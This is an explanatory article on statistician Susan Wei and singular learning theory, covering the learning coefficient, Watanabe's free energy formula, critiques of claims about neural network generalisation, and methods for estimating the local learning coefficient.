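# Susan Wei on singular learning theory and deep learning

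## Susan Wei's career and the theory of singular models

Susan Wei is a statistician at Monash University in Melbourne who studies deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. She, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and others have argued that neural networks are singular models, a kind of statistical model for which many textbook results fail, and that singular learning theory is the right foundation for understanding them. Sumio Watanabe, now professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo, developed the theory and was publishing its central theorems by 1999. Wei began working on it about two decades later, and nearly all her writing on it is with co-authors.

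### Career

Wei studied mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and earned her doctorate in statistics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2014, under Michael Kosorok and J. S. Marron. Her CV lists a postdoctoral position at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), an assistant professorship in biostatistics at the University of Minnesota from 2016, and a lectureship at the University of Melbourne from 2018. While at Melbourne, she was a visiting faculty researcher at Google DeepMind in Sydney. According to her home page, she has been an associate professor in Monash University's Department of Econometrics and Business Statistics since December 2024.

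Her early papers are on classical statistics and its medical uses, including a new version of the Cox model for survival data, hypothesis tests for high-dimensional data, and the control of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. A staff profile, the University of Melbourne's *Susan Wei*, describes a "classically-trained statistician" who "reinvented herself as a deep learning researcher" after she arrived there. Her main fellowship of those years was a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA) from the Australian Research Council, which she held from 2020 to 2023. In AMSI's *Meet the Speaker*, a 2021 interview with the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute, she said the award was for work on algorithmic fairness, but she also hoped to help explain the "unreasonable effectiveness" of deep learning. She had already started on this by October 2020, when *Deep Learning is Singular, and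 That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) offered deep learning researchers an "invitation" to Watanabe's theory. She and Murfet contributed equally to that paper, and the later journal version puts her name first.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w. For a neural network, w is the list of its d weights. The network computes an output f(x, w) from an input x, and adding Gaussian noise to that output turns it into a probability distribution. The data come from an unknown true distribution q.

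A Bayesian starts with a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameters that represents their assumptions before seeing data. To get the posterior, they multiply the prior at each w by the probability of the n observations under w, then rescale so that the total is one. This shifts probability toward parameters that fit the data well.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w is from the truth:

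K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

K(w) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It also equals the expected loss at w minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, so a smaller K means a lower expected loss. If K(w) = 0 for some w, the true distribution is realisable, and every such w is a true parameter.

The last ingredient is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Its (i, j) entry is the average over the data of the derivative of log p(x|w) in w_i times the derivative in w_j. The matrix is positive definite when a small step in any direction changes the distribution to first order, and fails to be when at least one direction produces no such change.

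A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. Fitting a straight line y = ax + b is a regular problem. There is one best pair (a, b), the loss around it is shaped like a bowl, and with enough data the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred near the bottom of the bowl. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as that Gaussian, and much of standard statistics relies on it.

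Now take about the smallest neural network there is, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with one hidden unit and two weights. Suppose the truth is zero, so that the outputs are pure noise. Then

K(a, b) = ½ a² · E[tanh²(bx)]

This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the true parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. The derivatives of the output are tanh(bx) in a and a·x·sech²(bx) in b. The first is zero for every x on the line b = 0, the second is zero for every x on the line a = 0, and both are zero at the origin. So the Fisher matrix is not positive definite at any point of the cross. Watanabe and Amari note in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine when the True Parameters* that the same is true of any network a·f(b, x) with f(0, x) = 0. The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian, whose contours are ellipses, so it cannot fit the cross however much data one collects.

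Bigger networks have the same problem because their parameters are redundant. Watanabe states in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that the Fisher matrix of a network with one hidden layer is degenerate exactly at those parameters whose function a network with fewer hidden units could also compute. Degeneracy is more widespread with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into a hidden unit and halving the weights going out leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet and colleagues show that in such networks the matrix is degenerate at every non-trivial weight vector. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) counts networks of virtually any architecture as singular.

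The cross appears only because the truth was exactly zero. If the truth were a₀·tanh(b₀x) with a₀ and b₀ both nonzero, the true parameters would be just two points, (a₀, b₀) and (−a₀, −b₀), with an ordinary bowl around each. The essay *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* disputes that realistic models are singular in the limit of infinite data. But real datasets are finite, and singularities then affect learning even when the truth is only close to them. Watanabe and Amari studied this in a simple model with one outer weight a and N inner weights b. They put the truth at a Kullback-Leibler distance from the singularities proportional to 1/n, about as close as n observations can resolve. They then compared the model's generalisation error, meaning the divergence from the truth to the learned prediction, with that of a regular model with N parameters. The singular model did better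 wherever the truth lay when N was four or more, but it did worse at some positions when N was 2 or 3.

### The learning coefficient

If the low-loss region is not an ellipse, one needs another way to describe it. Watanabe's way is to ask how fast its volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. As Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains, for small ε this volume is proportional to

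ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The whole number m is the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the example of a model with one parameter and loss w². The loss is at most ε on an interval of length 2√ε, so the learning coefficient λ is ½. In a regular model with d parameters, the loss forms a d-dimensional bowl, and the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The learning coefficient of a regular model is therefore half the parameter count and adds no information beyond that count.

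*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of a single parameter and gives two losses that show the difference. Both have two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and are easiest to work out on the square where each runs from −1 to 1.

The first loss is w₁² + w₂². The region where it is at most ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, which is the regular value d/2.

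The second is w₁²·w₂⁴, which is zero on both axes. When |w₂| ≤ ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the square qualifies, and this strip has area 4ε^(1/4). Outside the strip, w₁ must satisfy |w₁| ≤ √ε / w₂², which adds an area of 4ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The total is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = ¼.

At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008 per cent of the square, and the region for the second loss covers 19 per cent. Dividing ε by sixteen shrinks the disc's area sixteenfold but only halves the other region's. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error is halved.

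If the loss is a sum of squares in d′ of the d directions and flat in the rest, then λ = d′/2, so 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss. For the second loss above, 2λ = ½, which can't be a literal number of parameters. Murfet and colleagues concede that this "may be disconcerting" but hold that 2λ is still the only geometrically meaningful count.

The network a·tanh(bx) falls in between. Near the origin its K behaves like a²b², and the area where a²b² ≤ ε is 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). So λ = ½, which is half the regular value for two parameters, and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross.

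For more complicated losses, Watanabe uses resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It guarantees new coordinates u in which K becomes a single product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), while the volume element is multiplied by u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d). Each coordinate that appears in K then has a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and λ is the smallest of these ratios. The loss w₁²·w₂⁴ is already such a product, with ratios ½ and ¼. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies the volume element by |u₁|, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

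Watanabe applied this method in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* to a network with two hidden units, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), again with zero as the true function. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2. The network has λ = ⅔, the value at the origin, where all four weights are zero, because the most degenerate point determines λ for the whole model. Most of the other true parameters would give a coefficient of 1.

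Watanabe also proved that λ is at most d/2 if the prior is positive everywhere. The condition matters because Jeffreys' prior, often chosen as a neutral prior, is zero at the singularities, and with it λ is at least d/2.

### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters to a statistician because it controls the free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over the prior:

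F = −log ∫ p(x₁|w)···p(x_n|w) φ(w) dw

Lower is better, and Bayesians compare models by it. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved how it grows with the number of observations n. To leading order,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss on the data at the best parameter. A smaller correction, −(m − 1) log log n, appears when the multiplicity is above 1.

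The first term measures misfit, and every new observation adds to it. The second is a penalty for complexity, which can be derived roughly as follows. Apart from the misfit, the integral is roughly that of e^(−nK(w)). Parameters with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to it and those with K below 1/n contribute almost in full, so its value is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n. The penalty arises because only a small part of the parameter space fits the data, and it is smaller for a degenerate model because that part is larger. In a regular model the term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

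The proof requires the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of the parameters, and the original theorem also assumed a realisable truth. Later versions replace realisability with a weaker condition, relatively finite variance, which roughly requires that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other be at most a fixed multiple of its mean. Lau and colleagues admit that it is unclear how reasonable this is for real data. A bigger gap is that the theorem concerns the posterior, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which produces a single parameter. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

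The formula also applies to separate regions of a single model's parameter space, each with its own loss and learning coefficient. A region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy gets nearly all of the probability. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 lower than region B but a learning coefficient higher by 5. With 1,000 observations, A's lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 relative to B's, but its higher learning coefficient adds 35, so the posterior concentrates in B, even though B is less accurate. With 10,000 observations, the reduction is 100 and the addition is 46, so the posterior concentrates in A. The switch happens abruptly at around 4,200 observations. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, describes such jumps as phase transitions and warns that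 they make it hard to diagnose whether a learning process is working properly.

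## The argument that singularity lets large networks generalise

A modern neural network can have more weights than training examples. It is flexible enough to fit randomly assigned labels, yet after training on real labels it usually predicts new examples well. Murfet and colleagues argued in 2020 that part of this puzzle comes from judging singular models by statistical theory meant for regular ones. They called singularities necessary for large networks to have low generalisation error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites their paper for the argument that singular learning theory can serve as a framework for deep learning.

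### The penalty for complexity

The BIC's penalty of (d/2) log n rules out almost any large network. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images in ten classes, the penalty is about 5.4 million. Guessing all ten classes with equal probability requires no weights and has a total loss of only 115,000 (log 10 for each image). Guessing therefore scores better under the BIC than even a network that fits every image perfectly.

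Murfet and colleagues attribute this conclusion to "a serious mathematical error". The BIC relies on the Laplace approximation, which fails for singular models. For these the penalty should be λ log n, which can be far smaller. This removes the objection to large networks, but it doesn't show that any of them is a good model. In the example, the network beats guessing only if λ is below about 10,600, roughly a fiftieth of d/2, and the theorem doesn't give the value of λ for such a network.

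### Prediction error

The learning coefficient λ also governs the error of Bayesian prediction, which averages over all parameters, weighted by their posterior probability. Watanabe proved that the expected generalisation error is λ/n to leading order. This follows from the free energy formula, because the expected loss on the next observation equals the rise in expected free energy when that observation is added to the data. Going from n to n + 1 observations raises λ log n by about λ/n, and the rest of the rise is noise that no predictor could remove.

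Engineers usually predict with a single parameter, either the maximum likelihood estimate, which fits the data best, or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which has the highest posterior density. The expected error of either is C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a random process. In a regular model C = λ = d/2, so averaging over the posterior has no advantage once n is large. In a singular model C is generally greater than λ. Roughly speaking, there is a whole set of true parameters, and a point estimate lands on whichever part of that set best fits the noise in the sample.

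The last step of the argument is that λ depends on the true distribution in a singular model, whereas in a regular model it is always d/2. A network with more units than it needs can represent a simple function in many ways, so λ should be lower when the true distribution is simpler. The penalty on a large network would then depend on the complexity of what it learns and hardly at all on its size, which would be a form of Occam's razor.

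### Flatness

Deep learning researchers have long suspected that flat minima of the loss generalise better than sharp ones. They often measure flatness by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian is a sensible measure in a regular model, because if K is a sum of terms c_i·w_i² over all d directions, the volume of the region where K ≤ ε is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(c₁···c_d), so lower curvatures c_i mean a larger volume.

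When some directions are flat, having fewer curved directions makes the exponent smaller, while the curvatures affect only the constant in front. For example, on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, a steep trench, 10·w₁², is a hundred times more curved across its width than a shallow bowl, 0.1(w₁² + w₂²). Yet the trench's low-loss region is four times as large as the bowl's at ε = 0.0001 and forty times as large at ε = 0.000001. The bowl's region is still larger at ε = 0.01, so curvature can determine which region is larger when data are scarce.

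The Hessian of the trench has determinant zero, so any formula that divides by the determinant fails. Counting the nonzero eigenvalues doesn't fully solve the problem, because the losses w₁²·w₂⁴ and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their learning coefficients are ¼ and ½.

### Sampling the last layers

In the first of two experiments, Murfet and colleagues tested whether averaging beats a point estimate even when it covers only the last layer or two of a network. They generated data from a random network and fitted another of the same shape, so the truth was realisable. After training the whole network to a MAP estimate by gradient descent, they froze the early layers. They drew 1,000 samples from the posterior of the last two layers, which had 18 weights, or of the last layer alone, and averaged the predictions. They measured the error on 10,000 test points and repeated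 this for 30 datasets at each size. If the error is proportional to 1/n, plotting it against 1/n gives a straight line whose slope corresponds to λ or C.

| Early layers | Activation in the last layers | Last two layers sampled | Last layer sampled | MAP | Laplace, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 9.71 | 6.41 | 10.71 | 2,155 |
| 1 | ReLU | 3.12 | 3.15 | 5.34 | 1,121 |
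| 5 | none | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 2,039 |
| 5 | ReLU | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 1,416 |

Sampling beat the MAP estimate in all four settings, though only slightly in the third. Sampling two layers wasn't always better than sampling one, perhaps because the sampler works poorly on the singular geometry of two layers. The results support averaging over samples rather than using a point estimate, but they don't test the λ/n formula, because most of the network stayed frozen. Murfet and colleagues wrote in the 2022 journal version that, as far as they knew, researchers had checked that formula experimentally only in simple reduced-rank regression, a linear model.

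In the Laplace results, the slope with two layers was infinite because the Hessian was degenerate, as the theory predicts. With one layer, though, the output is linear in the remaining weights, and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian. A correctly computed Laplace approximation should then do about as well as sampling. The one-layer slopes above 1,000 probably reflect a numerical fault, so they are poor evidence about singularity.

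Training the MAP estimate on minibatches of 32, which is closer to normal practice, raised the three slopes in the five-layer ReLU case to 4.65, 3.53 and 6.26. With an unrealisable truth the slopes were 0.79, 1.14 and 1.65, but the straight line explained at most 28 per cent of the variation. These fits are too poor to support the journal version's conclusion that realisability makes no difference to the result. The 2020 preprint also gives slopes for the unrealisable case that are identical to the sixth decimal place under full-batch and minibatch training, so at least one set must be a copying mistake.

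### Estimating λ for a small network

In the second experiment, Murfet and colleagues estimated λ itself. Their model had two inputs, five hidden ReLU units and 21 parameters. Each dataset had 1,000 observations generated by a network of the same kind, with three, four or five active units arranged symmetrically around the origin.

They estimated λ using a theorem of Watanabe's about temperature. Raising the temperature gives the data less weight, so the posterior spreads out and the average total loss rises. The slope of that rise is λ, which is smaller around a degenerate solution because the loss increases more slowly there. They sampled at five temperatures and fitted a line.

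The estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for three, four and five active units. A regular model with 21 parameters would have λ = 10.5 (the journal version gives 10.75 by mistake). With 1,000 observations, the BIC penalty is 10.5 × 6.91 = 72.5, whereas λ = 0.555 gives a penalty of 3.8.

The paper presents the rise in estimated λ from 0.526 to 0.555 as confirmation that simpler truths have lower λ. The evidence for a trend is weak, because the steps are only 0.013 and 0.016, while the reported standard deviations are 0.027, 0.025 and 0.002. According to the journal version, each estimate averages three datasets.

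The small size of the estimates is a bigger problem. When all five units are active, rescaling each unit gives a five-dimensional set of true parameters. That leaves 16 directions in which the function changes. If K is quadratic in those directions, then λ = 8. The estimate is less than a fourteenth of that. Murfet and colleagues concluded that K is not quadratic near the true parameters.

A direct calculation suggests otherwise. The five units switch on along five different lines across the input square, so the derivatives of the output with respect to the 21 parameters span exactly 16 independent functions, three for each unit and one for the output constant. K therefore rises quadratically in all 16 directions, and λ is 8.

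The samples more likely came from a region away from the true parameters. A ReLU unit whose input is negative over the whole square outputs zero there, and small changes to its weights have no effect. If all five units are off, only the output constant matters and λ = ½, which is close to every reported estimate. The free energy formula also gives a lower value for this region. The temperatures centred on about 10, so the 1,000 observations counted for about 100. Predicting a constant then adds roughly 7 to the free energy through misfit and ½ log 100 = 2.3 through complexity, whereas the complexity penalty around the true parameters is 8 log 100 = 37. If this is right, the experiment shows how far a finite-sample estimate can be from the asymptotic value, but provides very little evidence about whether λ rises with the complexity of the truth. The theorem that λ ≤ d/2 is unaffected, but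 with λ = 8 the penalty for 1,000 observations is 55.3 against the BIC's 72.5, a much smaller saving than the reported estimates imply.

### Applying the theory to trained networks

The λ/n theorem doesn't cover the single parameter that SGD produces. According to the paper, the error of a point estimate is C/n, and the theory gives no reason to expect C to be small. To explain the accuracy of ordinary networks, one would have to show that SGD favours the same regions as the posterior and that the error of a typical run in those regions depends on λ.

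Nobody has shown this in general. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet said that carrying predictions over from Bayesian learning to SGD is "not a theoretically justified step", and he didn't expect a solution soon. There are partial results. *Math for AI safety* points to work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD as an approximation of a Bayesian update rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with noise of equal strength in every direction. Among solutions with zero loss, the noise pulls the weights from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and the pull grows without limit near the more singular regions. Real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than others, so the result doesn't transfer directly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026)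 still describes the link between the Bayesian theory and SGD training as conjectural.

The theorems are also asymptotic. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that in models with very many parameters the error at finite n could be enormous, even exponential in the number of parameters. Murfet told Filan that in one toy model the constant term of the free energy, which depends on the prior, was not negligible at the sample sizes his group used. Murfet considers the usefulness of the asymptotic formula an empirical question.

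A further difficulty is that no setting of a network's weights is likely to reproduce real data exactly. Murfet and colleagues list this "unrealisable" case as an open problem, and suggest that the power laws relating a language model's loss to the amount of training data may be a sign of new phenomena in it.

ReLU networks can break another assumption, that K is analytic. Even shifting the bias of a single ReLU unit gives a K with a discontinuous third derivative. The authors repeated their second experiment with SiLU, a smooth approximation to ReLU, and the estimates agreed to within 0.004. This agreement is less reassuring if the units were all off, since the two activations are then nearly identical.

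### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse (2023) made a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He argues that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise from limited data. With unlimited data, he says, classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation for any well-behaved learner. He doesn't object to treating networks as Bayesian, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling.

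Skalse compares a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points with a network of 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of digits. Both have far more parameters than data points, but one expects the polynomial to generalise badly, while the network generalises well. The difference must lie in their inductive bias, which is a learner's preference among the many functions that fit the data. That bias depends on the prior and on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. The main theorems of singular learning theory hold for almost any prior and almost any map, so in his view they can't explain what is special about networks.

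His counterexample is a 15-parameter model of fourth-degree polynomials, in which the coefficients are products of different numbers of parameters. He argues that a complicated solution such as x⁴ can have a lower learning coefficient, λ, than a simpler one that fits the same data. But if the products have one to five factors, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in this model, because each coefficient contributes ½ whatever its value, and only the multiplicity differs. Using the model a + (1 − b³)x⁴ and the single data point (1, 1) repairs the example. The constant function 1 fits with a = b = 1, where λ = 1. The function x⁴ fits with a = b = 0, where the loss is flatter in b and λ = ⅔, so the more complicated solution has the lower learning coefficient.

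Murfet accepted in the comments that such models exist. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution within a given model, and was never meant to measure a function's intrinsic simplicity. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterised models can generalise at all, subject to the assumptions about SGD, sample size and realisability, but he agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so in practice. The theory reduces that second question to why L₀, λ and ν are all low for networks on natural data, since the expected error of a typical posterior sample is about L₀ + (λ + ν)/n. Here L₀ is the loss of the best parameter and ν is another of Watanabe's quantities, the singular fluctuation. Skalse replied that he couldn't have described his own criticism better.

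They also agreed that enthusiasts had oversold the theory. Skalse criticised Jesse Hoogland's post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, among others, which connects more complex singularities with fewer effective parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation. Murfet defended the body of the post but granted that it could leave readers thinking the theory had solved more than it has. He saw the theory's value, for now, in understanding phase transitions.

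Skalse's own explanation is that far more of a network's weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit. A commenter objected that this argument doesn't single out neural networks either, because any simple parameter-function map, including the one for polynomials, gives little volume to very complicated functions.

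### Occam's razor in polynomial networks

Skalse said that low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks, but that the theory doesn't prove it. Mathematicians have since proved a version of this claim for networks with polynomial activation functions. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, networks with inactive neurons are singular points in the space of functions that the architecture can represent.

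In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) studied networks with activations of the form z^r. They call a parameter critical if the matrix of derivatives of the network's function has a lower rank there than at typical parameters. They call it a subnetwork if one can remove a neuron without changing the function, because its incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights are all zero, or it duplicates another neuron up to scale. They proved that when r is large enough, the critical parameters are exactly the subnetworks, so the most degenerate parameters are the ones that a smaller network could replace.

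The theorem requires an activation of degree r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where D is the largest layer width and L the number of layers. For three layers of width 10, the degree must exceed 72,900, which nobody would use. Kohn and colleagues also equate the local learning coefficient λ with half the rank, but this holds only where K is exactly quadratic. At a = b = 0 in the model a·tanh(bx), for example, the rank is 0 but λ is ½. They say that their analysis is not dynamical, so it doesn't show that training leads to subnetworks.

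*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact local learning coefficients for shallow networks with quadratic activations, without going through rank. It uses them to explain grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after fitting its training data. Among solutions that fit about equally well, the one with the lower λ becomes more favoured as the amount of data grows. Skalse himself had expected the theory to be useful for grokking.

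None of this shows whether small networks describe real data well. A commenter had put a similar argument to Skalse: if a network of width three generates the data, a network of width four has an unused neuron and therefore extra degeneracy, so it learns such data more easily. Skalse answered that the argument assumes networks' inductive bias already matches the world.

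## Tests where the correct value is known

The estimates of λ for the 21-parameter ReLU network were probably too low by a factor of more than fourteen, and nothing in the estimates themselves gave this away. To catch such errors, one needs models whose λ mathematicians have worked out exactly, and there are few of them. One is a network with a single input and H hidden tanh units without biases, when the true function is zero. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe showed in 2006 that it has

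λ = (H + i² + i) / (4i + 2)

where i is the largest whole number whose square is at most H. One unit gives ½ and two units give ⅔, the values found earlier. With 280 units, and so 560 weights, λ is 8.36, while a regular model of that size would have λ = 280. The formula grows roughly as half the square root of H, so for this truth the penalty on a large network really is small.

### Approximating the posterior

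Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, used this network and three other kinds of model to test a new way of approximating the posterior. Computing a neural network's exact posterior is rarely feasible, so variational inference replaces it with the closest member q of a simpler family of distributions. To find q, one minimises the variational free energy, which is the average total loss under q plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior. The variational free energy exceeds the true free energy by exactly the divergence of q from the posterior, so a lower value means a closer fit, even when the true free energy is unknown.

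The usual family is Gaussian, which suits singular models badly. Resolution of singularities suggests a better one. In the new coordinates u, the divergence K is a single product of powers (a monomial), so for large n the posterior is a mixture of pieces of the form

exp(−n·u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d)) · u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d)

each multiplied by a smooth positive function. Bhattacharya and colleagues had proposed in 2020 to approximate this with generalised gamma distributions, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to u^(2kλ−1)·exp(−βu^(2k)). Wei and Lau tightened their bound. They proved that when the multiplicity is 1, the gap between the variational and the true free energy stays bounded as n grows, at least in a simplified problem where expected losses replace the losses on the sample.

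One has to know the change of coordinates, but existing algorithms for finding it are far too slow for all but the simplest models. Wei and Lau therefore learn it with a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that reshapes a simple base distribution into a complicated one. They use a generalised gamma distribution as the base. Their bound doesn't cover the learned change of coordinates.

A better fit also doesn't guarantee better predictions. With the exact posterior, the same coefficient, λ, determines how both the free energy and the prediction error scale. With an approximation, the variational free energy grows as λ_vfe·log n and the prediction error shrinks as λ_vge/n, and the two coefficients generally differ. Nakajima and Watanabe had already shown that for linear networks either coefficient can be larger, depending on the layer sizes and the true function.

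Wei and Lau compared the gamma base with a standard Gaussian base, keeping the flow the same. They fitted models with 14 to 560 parameters to 30 datasets at each of ten sizes between 1,000 and 5,012 observations. When the flow was weak, the gamma base gave a clearly lower variational free energy for ReLU networks and for reduced-rank regression, which is a linear network with one hidden layer. The advantage shrank with the most flexible flow. Results for tanh networks were mixed, and the Gaussian base sometimes did better.

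A better fit consistently came with better prediction only in reduced-rank regression. For a tanh network with 115 hidden units and the weakest flow, the gamma base fitted worse but predicted better.

These results support the gamma base as a design, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Exact values of λ are known only for the reduced-rank models and the tanh networks with a zero truth. The gamma base was also much narrower than the standard Gaussian in the larger models, because its rate parameters β were n in one coordinate and d/2 in the others. A weak flow may have difficulty shrinking a wide base to the size of the posterior, so part of the gamma base's advantage may be unrelated to singularities. Wei and Lau did not test truly deep networks, because normalizing flows don't yet scale to them.

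### Estimating λ around one set of weights

The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids approximating the whole posterior. Lau and colleagues define it at a local minimum w* of the expected loss, and measure only the low-loss volume inside a small ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates can stretch this volume only by a bounded factor, so it does not change the exponent λ. Hessian-based measures of flatness lack this property, since rescaling the weights of a ReLU network changes them even though the function stays the same.

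To estimate the LLC, one lets the weights wander around w* and records how much the loss rises. According to the theorem about temperature used in the previous section, the average total loss exceeds its minimum by about λ/β at inverse temperature β. Rearranging gives the estimator

λ̂ = nβ[E L(w) − L(w*)], with β = 1/log n

Here L is the average loss on the data, and E is the average over the posterior near w* at that temperature. If L = w², the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = ½. If L = w⁴, the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = ¼. Both values are correct at any temperature. The choice of 1/log n comes from Watanabe, who proved that at this temperature the average total loss matches the free energy to leading order.

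The average must stay local, or the sampler may drift away, as it probably did with the 21-parameter network. Lau and colleagues multiply the posterior by exp(−(γ/2)·|w − w*|²), which pulls the weights back towards w*. They then draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2)·[−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise of variance ε

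where L_m is the loss on a small batch of data and ε is now the step size. A step costs about as much as an ordinary training step, so the method works on large networks.

For L = w², the estimate becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is close to ½ only if γ, the strength of the pull, is much smaller than 2nβ. A strong pull therefore hides the shape of the loss, while a weak one lets the sampler move to a region of lower loss and can make λ̂ negative. Steps that are too small also cause underestimates, and steps that are too large cause overestimates or divergence. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that the method targets the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

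### Deep linear networks

They tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions. Such a network computes a simple function, multiplying its input by a product of matrices, W_M···W₂W₁, but its loss is complicated because many different sets of matrices have the same product. Aoyagi published an exact formula for these networks' λ in 2024. Its first part is r(H₀ + H_M − r)/2, where r is the rank of the true product and H₀ and H_M are the numbers of inputs and outputs. This is half the number of parameters needed to specify a matrix of rank r. The rest depends on how much wider than r the layers are. In randomly drawn networks, λ tends to fall as depth increases, even though the number of parameters rises.

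Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million. The largest had up to 40 hidden layers and widths of up to 3,000. To make the degeneracy more realistic, they gave each weight matrix a 50 per cent chance of having a randomly chosen rank. They produced between 100,000 and a million noiseless training examples from each network, ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth. The estimates from 545 runs, 54 of them in the largest class, matched the exact values across the whole range. They remained accurate when the sampler started from weights found by SGD instead of the true ones.

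This is the strongest evidence that the estimator works, since a method that merely counted parameters would fail badly. But Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the best parameters, whereas the estimates are for one randomly chosen best parameter. Lau and colleagues don't expect the two to differ much in linear networks, but they don't know, and the two do differ in the network with two tanh units. The data were also realisable by construction. The researchers' advice on choosing step sizes and chain lengths comes largely from their experience with linear networks, so the same settings may not suit other architectures.

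For nonlinear networks, Lau and colleagues could only check whether their estimates were consistent. On a small ReLU network, SGLD gave estimates similar to those of a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. The estimates also stayed the same when they rescaled adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, although they had to adjust the sampler by hand to match the rescaling. They published the work at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

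### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory's prediction of phase transitions. Wei and Murfet are among the co-authors. Their model comes from Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It squeezes six inputs into two numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

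f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one input is nonzero at a time. The matrix W assigns each of the six features an arrow in the plane, and b contains six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the 6-gon, all six arrows have the same length and point in evenly spaced directions. In the 5-gon, five arrows are equally long and evenly spaced, and the model does not represent the sixth feature.

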